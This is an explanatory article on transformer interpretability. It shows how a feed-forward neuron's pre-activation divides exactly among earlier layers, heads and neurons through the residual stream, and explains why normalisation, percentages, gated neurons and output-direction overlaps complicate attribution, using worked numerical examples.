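# How residual-stream directions show which earlier layers drive feed-forward neurons in transformers

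## What does a feed-forward neuron read from the residual stream?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, it has a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately. It consists of several hundred to many thousands of feed-forward neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector it receives.

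Researchers often want to know which earlier layers made a particular neuron active, such as one that is active when the text is about to name a capital city. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate some of the earlier layers' contributions exactly. In many other neural networks, the question has no simple answer because each layer transforms the previous layer's output.

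### A running sum of vectors

Before the first block, the model replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. A vector is a list of numbers of fixed length, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines the embedding as the sum of one vector for the word and one for its position in the text. The embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest and 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026).

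Every attention layer and every feed-forward layer computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the one already at that position. Write $x^{l-1}$ for the vector that enters block $l$. Leaving out a rescaling step that comes up below, the block does this:

$$u^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}, \qquad x^{l} = u^{l} + \mathrm{FF}^{l}(u^{l})$$

Within each block, the attention layer runs before the feed-forward layer, so a neuron in block 10 receives what that block's attention layer has added but nothing from the other neurons in its own layer. The attention layer's output is the sum of one vector from each of its attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information between positions.

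*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name residual stream for this running total and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays in the sum until some later layer adds its negative. The paper also points out that the individual entries of the vector have no special status, because rotating the whole space and all the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore talk about directions in the stream and seldom about individual entries.

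GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, so 36,864 neurons read from a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 of their directions can be perpendicular to one another, so most neurons must pick up at least a little unrelated output from other components.

Most open models follow this plan closely, but some recent ones do not. Gemma-2 normalises each layer's output once more before adding it to the stream, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains, so the stream receives a rescaled version of the vector the layer computed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on that model family, describes a larger change, a wider residual stream made of several parallel ones. At each layer, learned weights blend the streams into one input, spread the layer's output back over them, and mix the streams with each other. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied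 the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* Switching off the mixing in the later half of the model raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the earlier half. Following an early layer's vector forward in such a model requires following the mixing too. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes.

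### What an inner product measures

A neuron responds to the stream through an inner product. To take the inner product of two vectors, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Imagine a model with only two dimensions, a neuron with the weight vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a stream that currently holds $x = (3, 1)$. Then

$$w \cdot x = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$$

Since $w$ has length 1, the 2.6 is how far $x$ extends in the direction of $w$. The vector $(4, -3)$ is longer than $x = (3, 1)$, but its inner product with $w$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$ because the two are perpendicular. The vector $(-3, -1)$, which points the opposite way from $x$, gives $-2.6$.

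The inner product depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as the angle between them. Doubling the weight vector to $(1.2, 1.6)$ doubles the result to 5.2, though the angle stays the same. Some papers instead use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by both lengths and so depends only on the angle. Cosine similarity is useful for comparing directions, but a neuron's activation is computed from the inner product.

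Researchers say that the neuron "reads" the direction $w$ from the stream, meaning only that it computes the inner product of $w$ and $x$. The part of $x$ perpendicular to $w$ does not affect the result, however large it is.

### From input direction to output direction

The weight vector $w$ is the neuron's input direction. To the inner product the neuron adds a constant $b$, its bias, and the result is the pre-activation. A nonlinear function $f$ then turns the pre-activation into the activation:

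$$z = w \cdot \hat{x} + b, \qquad a = f(z)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the stream after normalisation. The simplest choice of $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, 2026). GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero. For moderately negative inputs, the output is slightly below zero, with a minimum of about $-0.17$.

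Each neuron has a second weight vector $v$, its output direction, and it adds its activation $a$ times $v$ to the stream. We can give the neuron from the example a bias of $-1$, the ReLU function and the output direction $(-1, 0.5)$, ignoring normalisation for the moment. When the stream is $(3, 1)$, the pre-activation and activation are both 1.6, so the neuron adds $(-1.6, 0.8)$ and the stream becomes $(1.4, 1.8)$. When the stream is $(4, -3)$, the pre-activation is $-1$, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing.

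Training sets both directions, and afterwards they are the same for every text. Only the activation varies. The output of the whole layer is the sum over its neurons, plus one constant vector $c$ in models that have biases:

$$\mathrm{FF}(u) = \sum_i a_i v_i + c$$

The nonlinear function works on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from the entries of the residual stream, because rotating the list of activations would change what the layer does. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to expect that single neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

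### Keys and values

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from an older comparison between feed-forward layers and a memory that stores key-value pairs. Such a memory compares its input with every key and returns a combination of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. The transformer's designers noticed the resemblance in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) asked what these memories store in a trained model.

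"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampling ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for recurring patterns in the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, mostly in wording in the lower layers and in topic in the upper layers. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

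The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each output direction into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the word that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% they give for random guessing. The experiment connects neurons with text, but it doesn't show which earlier layers turned that text into a vector the neuron responds to.

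Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary neurons with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into simpler features. The two scored in a similar range on most measures.

Papers use different names for a neuron's input direction, activation and output direction. Geva and colleagues call them the key, memory coefficient and value, respectively. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) call the input and output directions the subkey and subvalue, or the fc1 and fc2 vectors after the weight matrices that hold them, and call the activation a coefficient score. Some papers store input directions as the rows of a matrix and others as the columns, but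 the computation is the same. Attention layers also have keys and values, but these are different vectors that the model computes afresh for each text, whereas a neuron's key and value are fixed weights.

### Normalisation and gating

Nearly all current models are pre-norm, meaning that each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream and the normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes the original transformer as post-norm, meaning that it normalised the stream after each addition. This rescaled everything that earlier layers had written.

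The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The subtraction, the gain and the offset work the same way on every text, so one can absorb them into the neuron's input direction and bias. What remains is the division. Its divisor, the normalisation scale $s$, differs from text to text and from position to position. With the other steps absorbed, the pre-activation of a neuron becomes

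$$z = \frac{w \cdot x}{s} + b$$

RMSNorm omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction and offset, and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Zhang and Sennrich argued in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) that LayerNorm is useful because of its rescaling, and they got comparable results from RMSNorm with 7% to 64% less running time. Most open-weight language models since 2023 use it, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). For the stream $(3, 1)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, so the reading of 2.6 shrinks to 1.16. Doubling the stream to $(6, 2)$ leaves the normalized reading at 1.16. The scale depends on the entire stream, including the parts perpendicular to $w$, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that the stream can grow with depth in pre-norm models. When the stream grows, a vector of a given size adds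 less to a late neuron's reading than to an early one's.

Llama-type models also have a different kind of neuron, the gated neuron, with two input directions. It takes two readings of the stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot \hat{x}) \times (w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

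Swish, also known as SiLU, has much the same shape as GELU, which the Gemma models use instead. The second reading has no nonlinear function, so the activation can be strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. With a gate reading of 2 and a second reading of $-3$, the activation is about $-5.3$, and the neuron subtracts its output direction from the stream. An earlier layer can therefore affect a gated neuron through either reading, and whether increasing one raises the activation depends on the sign of the other. Model code usually labels the weights "gate", "up" (the second input direction) and "down" (the output direction), and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same names.

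### Two meanings of "drive"

When a paper reports that an earlier layer drives a neuron, this may mean that the layer contributed part of the neuron's pre-activation. The pre-activation comes from the inner product of the neuron's input weights with the residual stream, which is a sum of vectors, so each vector contributes a definite positive or negative amount. Calculating these contributions takes one run of the model.

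Or the paper may mean that the neuron would have behaved differently without the layer. Arithmetic on the original run cannot settle this in general, because the claim is about a run that did not take place. Testing it requires replacing the layer's output with something else, letting the model compute the rest, and checking the neuron again. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines causal attribution as this comparison between a normal run and an altered one.

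A layer's direct contribution to a neuron's pre-activation can differ from its effect on the neuron's activation. Suppose an earlier layer contributes $+3$ to a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is $-5$. Without that contribution, the pre-activation would be $-8$ if nothing else changed, and the activation would still be zero. A layer can also contribute nothing directly to the neuron but determine what a later attention head writes, and through that head whether the neuron becomes active.

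*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which presents a method for measuring contributions in the first sense, states that a component can make a large contribution without being causally necessary. If an intervention on a component changes the result on average, the component can affect the result, but according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), this does not establish whether the result on a particular input would have been different without the component. That claim needs separate evidence.

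## How is a neuron's activation divided among the earlier layers?

Researchers can calculate every earlier component's direct contribution to a neuron from a single run of the model. They record the vector each component added to the residual stream at the neuron's position, take its inner product with the neuron's input direction, and divide by the normalisation scale. These numbers, plus the neuron's bias, add up to its pre-activation. Dividing the activation itself is harder, and for gated neurons there is no single correct way to do it.

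### From the running sum to the pre-activation

Write the stream that reaches the neuron's layer as a sum over components:

$$x = \sum_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the vector that component $i$ adds to the residual stream. The components are the embedding and every attention and feed-forward layer that runs before the neuron's own layer. In a model like GPT-2, they also include the constant vectors from the layers' biases.

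The exact list depends on the model. In the Pythia models, the feed-forward layer runs in parallel with the attention layer of the same block, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* notes, so a neuron receives nothing from that attention layer. In Gemma-2, one has to record each layer's output after the model's extra normalisation step. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, recording the output before that step works for Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma-2 it gave sums that differed from the actual stream by a median relative error of 0.94. Recording it afterwards reduced the error to $8.0 \times 10^{-8}$, about the size of rounding error. Comparing the sum with the actual stream before attributing anything can catch such mistakes.

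The neuron reads the stream after normalisation. LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{s} + \beta, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the $d$ entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\gamma$ is the learned gain, $\beta$ is the learned offset and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

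Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, subtracting $\mu$ from the whole stream gives the same result as subtracting each component's own average from that component and then adding the results. Subtracting a vector's average from each of its entries is called centring. For example, the vector $(3, 4, 3, 2)$ has an average of 3, so its centred version is $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. We write $\bar{c}_i$ for the centred output of component $i$.

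We can fold the gain and offset into the neuron's weights and bias. Let $w_0$ and $b_0$ be the weight vector and bias stored in the model. Multiplying the stream's entries by the gain and then by the weights is the same as multiplying them by the product of the two, so the effective input direction is $w = w_0 \odot \gamma$. The offset adds the same amount, $w_0 \cdot \beta$, on every text, so the effective bias is $b = b_0 + w_0 \cdot \beta$. For example, if the stored weights are $(2, 1, -1, -0.5)$ and the gain is $(0.5, 1, 1, 2)$, the effective input direction is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. If the offset is $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ and the stored bias is $-1$, the effective bias is $-1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0$.

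Putting these steps together gives

$$z = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot \bar{c}_i}{s} + b$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* derives the division in this form. *Every Component Is a Lookup* applies the gain to the components instead of the weights, which gives the same numbers. For RMSNorm, there is no centring or offset, and $s$ is the root mean square.

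This decomposition is exact for the run that produced the vectors. Splitting the stream, centring the parts and folding in the gain and offset are valid on any text, because these operations are linear. The scale $s$ is computed from the complete stream and is not linear in the components, but the formula treats it as fixed when dividing each part. The sum is still correct, because every part was divided by the same $s$ in that run. However, the formula doesn't give the pre-activation for a run with one component missing, because $s$ would generally be different.

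### An example with four components

In this example, a neuron has input direction $w = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and bias 0, and four components have written to the stream. Their outputs are already centred, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result.

| Component | Output | Inner product with $w$ | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | $(2, 0, -1, -1)$ | 4 | 2.53 |
| B | $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | 4 | 2.53 |
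| C | $(-2, 0, 1, 1)$ | −4 | −2.53 |
| D | $(0, 1, 0, -1)$ | 2 | 1.26 |
| Sum | $(1, 2, -1, -2)$ | 6 | 3.79 |

The squares of the stream's entries are 1, 4, 1 and 4, which average 2.5. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the scale is $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.58. Dividing the inner products by this scale gives the last column.

A and B contribute equally, although A is longer, because A equals B plus $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, which is perpendicular to $w$. C is the exact opposite of A, so the two cancel, and the stream would contain the same vector if neither had written anything. The equal values for A and B in the table correctly describe what each component added, but they don't imply that the neuron depends on A and C as a pair.

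### Can normalisation be left out?

Many papers write the neuron's formula without normalisation. In their work on neuron-level attribution, Yu and Ananiadou take the inner product of the input direction with the unnormalised residual stream. In their follow-up, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024), they omit biases and layer normalisation from the equations and cite earlier studies that did the same.

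Leaving out the division by the scale does not change how components rank for one neuron at one position in one text, because it changes all their contributions by the same factor. The scale varies between texts, however. A component whose output has an inner product of 4 with the input direction contributes 2.53 when the scale is 1.58, but only 1.26 when the scale is twice as large. Anyone who compares contributions across texts without dividing by the scale would first have to check how much it varies in those texts at that layer.

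The gain, however, changes the direction that the neuron reads. With the stored weights $(2, 1, -1, -0.5)$ and no gain, the inner products for A, B, C and D would be 5.5, 4.5, −5.5 and 1.5. They still add up to 6, but A now appears to contribute more than B. Leaving out centring can also distort the contributions. If the input direction's entries don't add up to zero, a component that adds the same number to every entry of the stream has a nonzero inner product with that direction, even though LayerNorm removes the addition before the neuron reads the stream. Folding the gain into the weights and centring the components takes very little computation, so there is little reason to approximate.

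### Layers, heads, source tokens and neurons

Each layer's output is itself a sum, so the same calculation also works for its parts. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, and a feed-forward layer's contribution is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus that of its bias vector, if it has one.

Yu and Ananiadou give the sizes for Llama-7B, which has 32 blocks, each with 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions and 11,008 feed-forward neurons. A neuron in the last block receives the embedding, the output of 32 attention layers and the output of 31 feed-forward layers. At the tenth token of a text, this gives the following numbers of contributions:

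| How finely the stream is divided | Number of contributions |
|---|---:|
| Whole layers | 64 |
| Attention heads, with feed-forward layers left whole | 1,056 |
| Attention heads by source token, with feed-forward layers left whole | 10,272 |
| Feed-forward neurons and attention dimensions | 472,321 |

A source token is a position from which a head collects information. For each of these positions, the head computes a vector and multiplies it by an attention weight, and the head's output is the sum of the results. If $o_p$ is the centred vector from position $p$ and $\alpha_p$ is its attention weight, then position $p$ contributes

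$$\frac{\alpha_p \, (w \cdot o_p)}{s}$$

to the neuron through that head. The attention weights come from the run, so this division is exact too.

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used this formula to look for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of a text. In the first layer, the vector a head collects from a position depends only on the token there and its place in the text. Gibson could therefore estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute to a neuron if it appeared earlier in the text, without running the model on large amounts of text.

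This required several approximations. Gibson combined six heads that spread their attention widely, and replaced their separate preferences for near or distant positions with a single curve. The simplified attention patterns typically put about 5% of the attention on different positions from the real ones. Gibson also treated the normalisation scale before the feed-forward layer as depending only on the current token and its position. For each head, he took the denominator that makes the attention weights add up to 1 from one "calibration text". He kept the current token fixed as "the", halfway through the model's maximum text length.

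For each neuron, Gibson ranked the vocabulary by the size of each token's contribution. He kept the neurons whose twentieth-largest contribution exceeded a threshold, chosen so that at least 100 neurons passed. One of them, neuron 704, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its most positive contributions come from tokens such as "British", "London", "favour" and "centre", and its most negative from "program", "mom", "favor" and "center". The neuron adds up small contributions from many tokens, so no single one of these words has to be present.

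In later layers, a source token's contribution is harder to interpret. By block 20, the stream at the position of the word "London" also contains whatever earlier attention layers brought there from other words. The formula still gives the exact amount that arrived from that position, but that amount is no longer due to the word "London" alone.

At the finest level, an earlier feed-forward neuron $k$ with activation $a_k$ and output direction $v_k$ contributes

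$$\frac{a_k \, (w \cdot \bar{v}_k)}{s}$$

where $\bar{v}_k$ is the centred output direction. The inner product depends only on the weights, while the activation and scale depend on the text. Attention layers allow a similar division. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* treats each dimension of the vector that the heads have collected as a unit with its own activation and a fixed output direction. These activations can be strongly negative as well as positive.

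The same method works whether or not the earlier neuron is gated, because either kind adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* splits the output of gated layers among their neurons along a chosen direction, and the sum of the parts matched the layer's total with a relative error of $7.4 \times 10^{-8}$.

Dividing the activation by head instead of by layer can change the result considerably. If A and C in the example were two heads of the same layer, the layer's contribution would be 0, but one head would contribute 2.53 and the other −2.53. A small contribution from a layer may therefore mean either that its parts wrote almost nothing along the neuron's input direction or that they wrote large amounts that cancelled out.

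### Plotting the reading over depth

A plot of the running total can also show how the contributions to a neuron build up through the model. Each point is the inner product of the neuron's input direction with the sum of the components the model has computed so far. A steep rise at a layer means that the layer wrote a vector with a large positive inner product with that direction.

For the plot to agree with the division above, every point must have the same divisor, namely the scale at the neuron's own layer. It may seem more natural to normalise each partial sum by its own scale, as if the neuron were reading the stream at that depth, but this gives a different curve. If the four components write in alphabetical order, the two versions look like this:

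| After component | Inner product of partial sum | Divided by final scale | Divided by scale at that depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 2.53 | 3.27 |
| B | 8 | 5.06 | 3.77 |
| C | 4 | 2.53 | 4.00 |
| D | 6 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

With the final scale, each step in the curve equals one component's direct contribution, so the curve falls by 2.53 when C writes and rises by 1.26 when D writes. With a separate scale at each depth, the curve instead rises at C and falls at D, because each component also changes the stream's length. C lowers the inner product but shortens the stream by a larger factor, leaving it at $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which points exactly along the input direction and has a scale of only 1. D then raises the inner product but lengthens the stream by a larger factor.

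The separately normalised curve still shows the depth at which the stream already points in a direction that would activate the neuron. However, its steps are not contributions, and a paper that uses such a plot should state the divisor. The height of either curve partway through also depends on the order in which the components write. The peak of 5.06 appears only because B writes before C, while the contributions would be the same in any order.

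### Why percentages can mislead

Reporting contributions as percentages of the pre-activation can be misleading when some of them are negative. In the example, A and B would each account for 67%, C for −67% and D for 33%. These add up to 100%, but saying that A accounts for two thirds of the neuron's input suggests that no other contribution can be larger than one third, when B also supplies two thirds.

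The problem gets worse as the total approaches zero. Suppose a fifth component has an inner product of −5 with the input direction. The total falls from 6 to 1, and A's share rises from 67% to 400%, although A's vector hasn't changed. If the fifth component's inner product were −7, the total would be −1 and A's share would be −400%, even though A still pushes the neuron upwards.

Cancellation on this scale occurs in real models. Yu and Ananiadou scored every feed-forward neuron in Llama-7B by how much it raised the log probability of the correct answer. These scores differ from contributions to a later neuron's pre-activation, but they also have mixed signs. For questions whose answer is a language, the scores of all the neurons added up to 2.5, while the positive scores alone added up to 77.4. The top 100 neurons together scored 6.4, which is 256% of the total.

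Dividing the absolute value of each contribution by the sum of the absolute values keeps percentages from exceeding 100. In the four-component example, A, B and C would then each have 29% and D would have 14%. These figures show how strongly each component pushed, but they hide the fact that C pushed in the opposite direction from A and B. *Every Component Is a Lookup* criticizes an earlier method, Information Flow Routes, for the same problem. That method's scores have no sign, so a component that suppresses a result looks like one that promotes it.

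The method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* passes credit backwards through the model from one component to the next, dividing it at each step in proportion to signed contributions. Dividing by a total near zero would multiply the credit enormously, so the method sets a floor on the denominator. As a result, the total credit is only approximately preserved from step to step.

For a single neuron, it is clearest to report each layer's signed contribution, the bias and the total. The bias should be listed separately because it belongs to no earlier layer. If the bias is −3 and the contributions add up to 4, the pre-activation is 1, so percentages of the pre-activation would be four times as large as percentages of the summed contributions.

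### From pre-activation to activation

So far we have divided only the pre-activation. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, and applying it to the sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each contribution and adding the results. This hardly matters in the four-component example, because ReLU leaves the pre-activation of 3.79 unchanged and GELU changes it by less than 0.001.

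Values closer to zero need a rule, and a common one is to multiply every contribution by the ratio of activation to pre-activation. Suppose two components contribute 2 and −1.5 to a GELU neuron with no bias. The pre-activation is 0.5 and the activation is about 0.35, so the ratio is 0.69 and the two components receive 1.38 and −1.04, which add up to the activation. Using the slope of GELU at that point, about 0.87, would instead give 1.73 and −1.30, which add up to 0.43. The slope predicts the effect of a very small change in a component, but it doesn't divide up the neuron's activation.

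Yu and Ananiadou compare components by their inner products alone, reasoning that the nonlinear function usually doesn't affect their relative values. The ratio rule supports this for a single neuron in a single run, because it multiplies all the contributions by the same number. With GELU or Swish, that number is positive, so the order of the contributions stays the same. With ReLU, the number is 0 whenever the pre-activation is negative, so every component's share of the activation is 0, however large its contribution to the pre-activation.

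### Gated neurons have no unique division

Call a gated neuron's two readings of the stream the gate reading $g$ and the up reading $u$. Each reading is an inner product with the normalised stream, so each divides exactly among the earlier components, just as the pre-activation of an ordinary neuron does. If component $i$ contributes $g_i$ to the gate reading and $u_i$ to the up reading, and there are no biases, then

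$$g = \sum_i g_i, \qquad u = \sum_i u_i$$

The activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g) \times u$. Since $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ equals $g$ times $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, we can multiply out the two sums:

$$a = \sigma(g) \left( \sum_i g_i u_i + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i u_j \right)$$

The terms $g_i u_i$ each involve a single component, while the cross terms $g_i u_j$ ($i \neq j$) multiply one component's contribution to the gate reading by another's contribution to the up reading. Four components give four single-component terms and 12 cross terms. The 64 layer-level components of Llama-7B's last block give 4,032 cross terms. The factor $\sigma(g)$ also depends on all the components.

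A small example shows why the cross terms are a problem. Suppose component P contributes 2 to the gate reading only, and component Q contributes 3 to the up reading only. The activation is $0.881 \times 2 \times 3$, or about 5.28, and all of it comes from the cross term. If either reading were zero, the activation would be zero. One could give all the credit to P for opening the gate or to Q for supplying the value that passed through, and the arithmetic provides no reason to prefer either answer.

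Attribution methods therefore adopt a convention. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the "half rule", which halves the credit that flows back through each side of a product. They also hold the normalisation scale and the factor $\sigma(g)$ at their values from the run. Under these rules, component $i$ receives

$$\sigma(g) \left( g_i u_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} (g_i u_j + g_j u_i) \right)$$

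Each component thus receives its own term plus half of every cross term that includes it. P and Q receive 2.64 each.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, instead give the gate path and the up path adjustable weights that must add up to 1. They replace the gate's nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input. With weights of 0.2 for the gate and 0.8 for the up path, P would receive 1.06 and Q 4.23 in the same case. These shares also add up to 5.28, so we can't choose between the two conventions by checking that the shares equal the total.

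Both groups developed their methods to attribute a model's output, and they judge the methods by whether changing the highest-scoring parts changes that output. Arora and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the activations of all the others with averages reproduced the model's preference almost completely. This is good evidence that the scores find important neurons, but much weaker evidence that an equal split between the gate and up readings is right, since other splits might select many of the same neurons.

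When studying what drives a particular gated neuron, it is safer to report the gate and value readings separately. Each divides exactly among the earlier components, and together they show whether a component opened the gate, supplied the value or did both.

### The formula for Llama-7B

The distinction affects how to read one of the main studies in this field, in which Yu and Ananiadou analysed GPT2-large and Llama-7B with a single formula. The formula gives each feed-forward neuron one subkey (its input direction) and one subvalue (its output direction). This fits GPT2-large, whose feed-forward layers have two weight matrices. Llama-7B's layers have three because its neurons are gated, so the formula omits one of each neuron's two input directions.

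Neither the paper nor Yu and Ananiadou's project page specifies whether the subkey for Llama-7B is the gate vector or the up vector. Their 2024 study of arithmetic in Llama-7B uses the same two-matrix formula. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to check which vector the released code uses.

The omission matters most for their ranking of the layers that activate Llama-7B's important feed-forward neurons. They based this ranking on inner products with the subkeys, so if each subkey is a single input direction, the ranking covers only one of the two readings. A layer could rank low and still have a large effect through the other reading. Their ranking of the earlier neurons that activate important attention neurons doesn't have this problem, because what they call an attention neuron has no gate and only one subkey, which is a row of the head's value matrix.

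## What do inner products with output directions show?

A neuron's activation depends on its input direction, but many papers compare output directions instead. Some track how far the residual stream extends along a neuron's output direction from layer to layer, and others look for neurons that write similar vectors. These comparisons can show whether a neuron strengthens or cancels what the stream already contains, but not what made the neuron active.

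### Four inner products

Take a later neuron with input direction $w$, two earlier neurons $j$ and $k$ with output directions $v_j$ and $v_k$, and a stream $x$. As before, $w$ includes the gain, and in models with LayerNorm all written vectors are centred. Papers report four different inner products between these vectors:

| Name used here | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $w \cdot x$ | The later neuron's pre-activation, before scale and bias |
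| Virtual weight | $w \cdot v_k$ | How much the reading rises for each unit of neuron $k$'s activation |
| Stream overlap | $v_k \cdot x$ | Whether adding $v_k$ strengthens or cancels what is in the stream |
| Output overlap | $v_j \cdot v_k$ | Whether two neurons write similar vectors |

Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights as implicit connections between any two layers, even those with other layers between them. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives all the virtual weights between the two. For two feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, this produces a table of 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, numbers. Each virtual weight is fixed, but an earlier neuron's direct contribution to a later one also depends on the earlier neuron's activation and the normalisation scale. A gated neuron has two virtual weights from each earlier neuron, one for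 the gate reading and one for the up reading.

Stream overlap concerns how a neuron's output affects what is already in the stream. The two-dimensional neuron from the first section had output direction $v = (-1, 0.5)$ and added 1.6 times this vector to the stream $(3, 1)$. This changed $v \cdot x$ from $-2.5$ to $-0.5$, so the neuron cancelled most of the stream's component along $v$. An activation of 2 would have cancelled all of it. An activation of $-1.6$, which a gated neuron could produce, would have strengthened the component, changing $v \cdot x$ to $-4.5$. Telling strengthening from cancelling therefore requires the sign of the activation as well as the sign of the overlap. The activation of 1.6 followed from the input direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the bias, so the overlap does not explain it.

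A plot of the residual stream's inner product with a neuron's output direction across layers is easy to misread. If the inner product jumps at layer 8, then layer 8 wrote something similar to what the neuron writes. But the neuron itself may be inactive on that text, and layer 8 may have contributed nothing to its pre-activation.

Output overlap is even weaker evidence about causes. If two neurons write exactly parallel vectors, every later neuron reads them in the same proportion, but a high cosine doesn't guarantee this. Suppose $v_j$ and $v_k$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. A later neuron whose unit-length input direction points along $v_j - v_k$ has a virtual weight of 0.22 from the first neuron and $-0.22$ from the second, so the two push it in opposite directions even though they write in nearly the same direction.

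### Changing the coordinates

There is a more general reason to treat the reading and the virtual weight differently from the two overlaps. Imagine a transformer without normalisation, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Multiply every vector that any component writes to the stream by $M$, and multiply every vector that reads from the stream by the transposed inverse of $M$:

$$x' = Mx, \qquad v' = Mv, \qquad w' = M^{-\top} w$$

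The two changes cancel whenever a component reads the stream:

$$w' \cdot x' = w^\top M^{-1} M x = w \cdot x$$

Every activation and every output probability stays the same, so this is the same model with its weights stored differently. Virtual weights also stay the same, because they too pair an input direction with a written vector. The overlaps pair two written vectors, and nothing cancels:

$$v' \cdot x' = v^\top M^\top M x$$

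For example, let $M$ stretch the second dimension by a factor of three. The stream $(3, 1)$ becomes $(3, 3)$ and the input direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.267)$. Add an earlier neuron $k$ with output direction $(1, 2)$, and keep $v = (-1, 0.5)$ for the neuron that reads the stream:

| Inner product | Original | After stretching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, $w \cdot x$ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Virtual weight, $w \cdot v_k$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
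| Stream overlap, $v \cdot x$ | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Output overlap, $v \cdot v_k$ | 0 | 8 |

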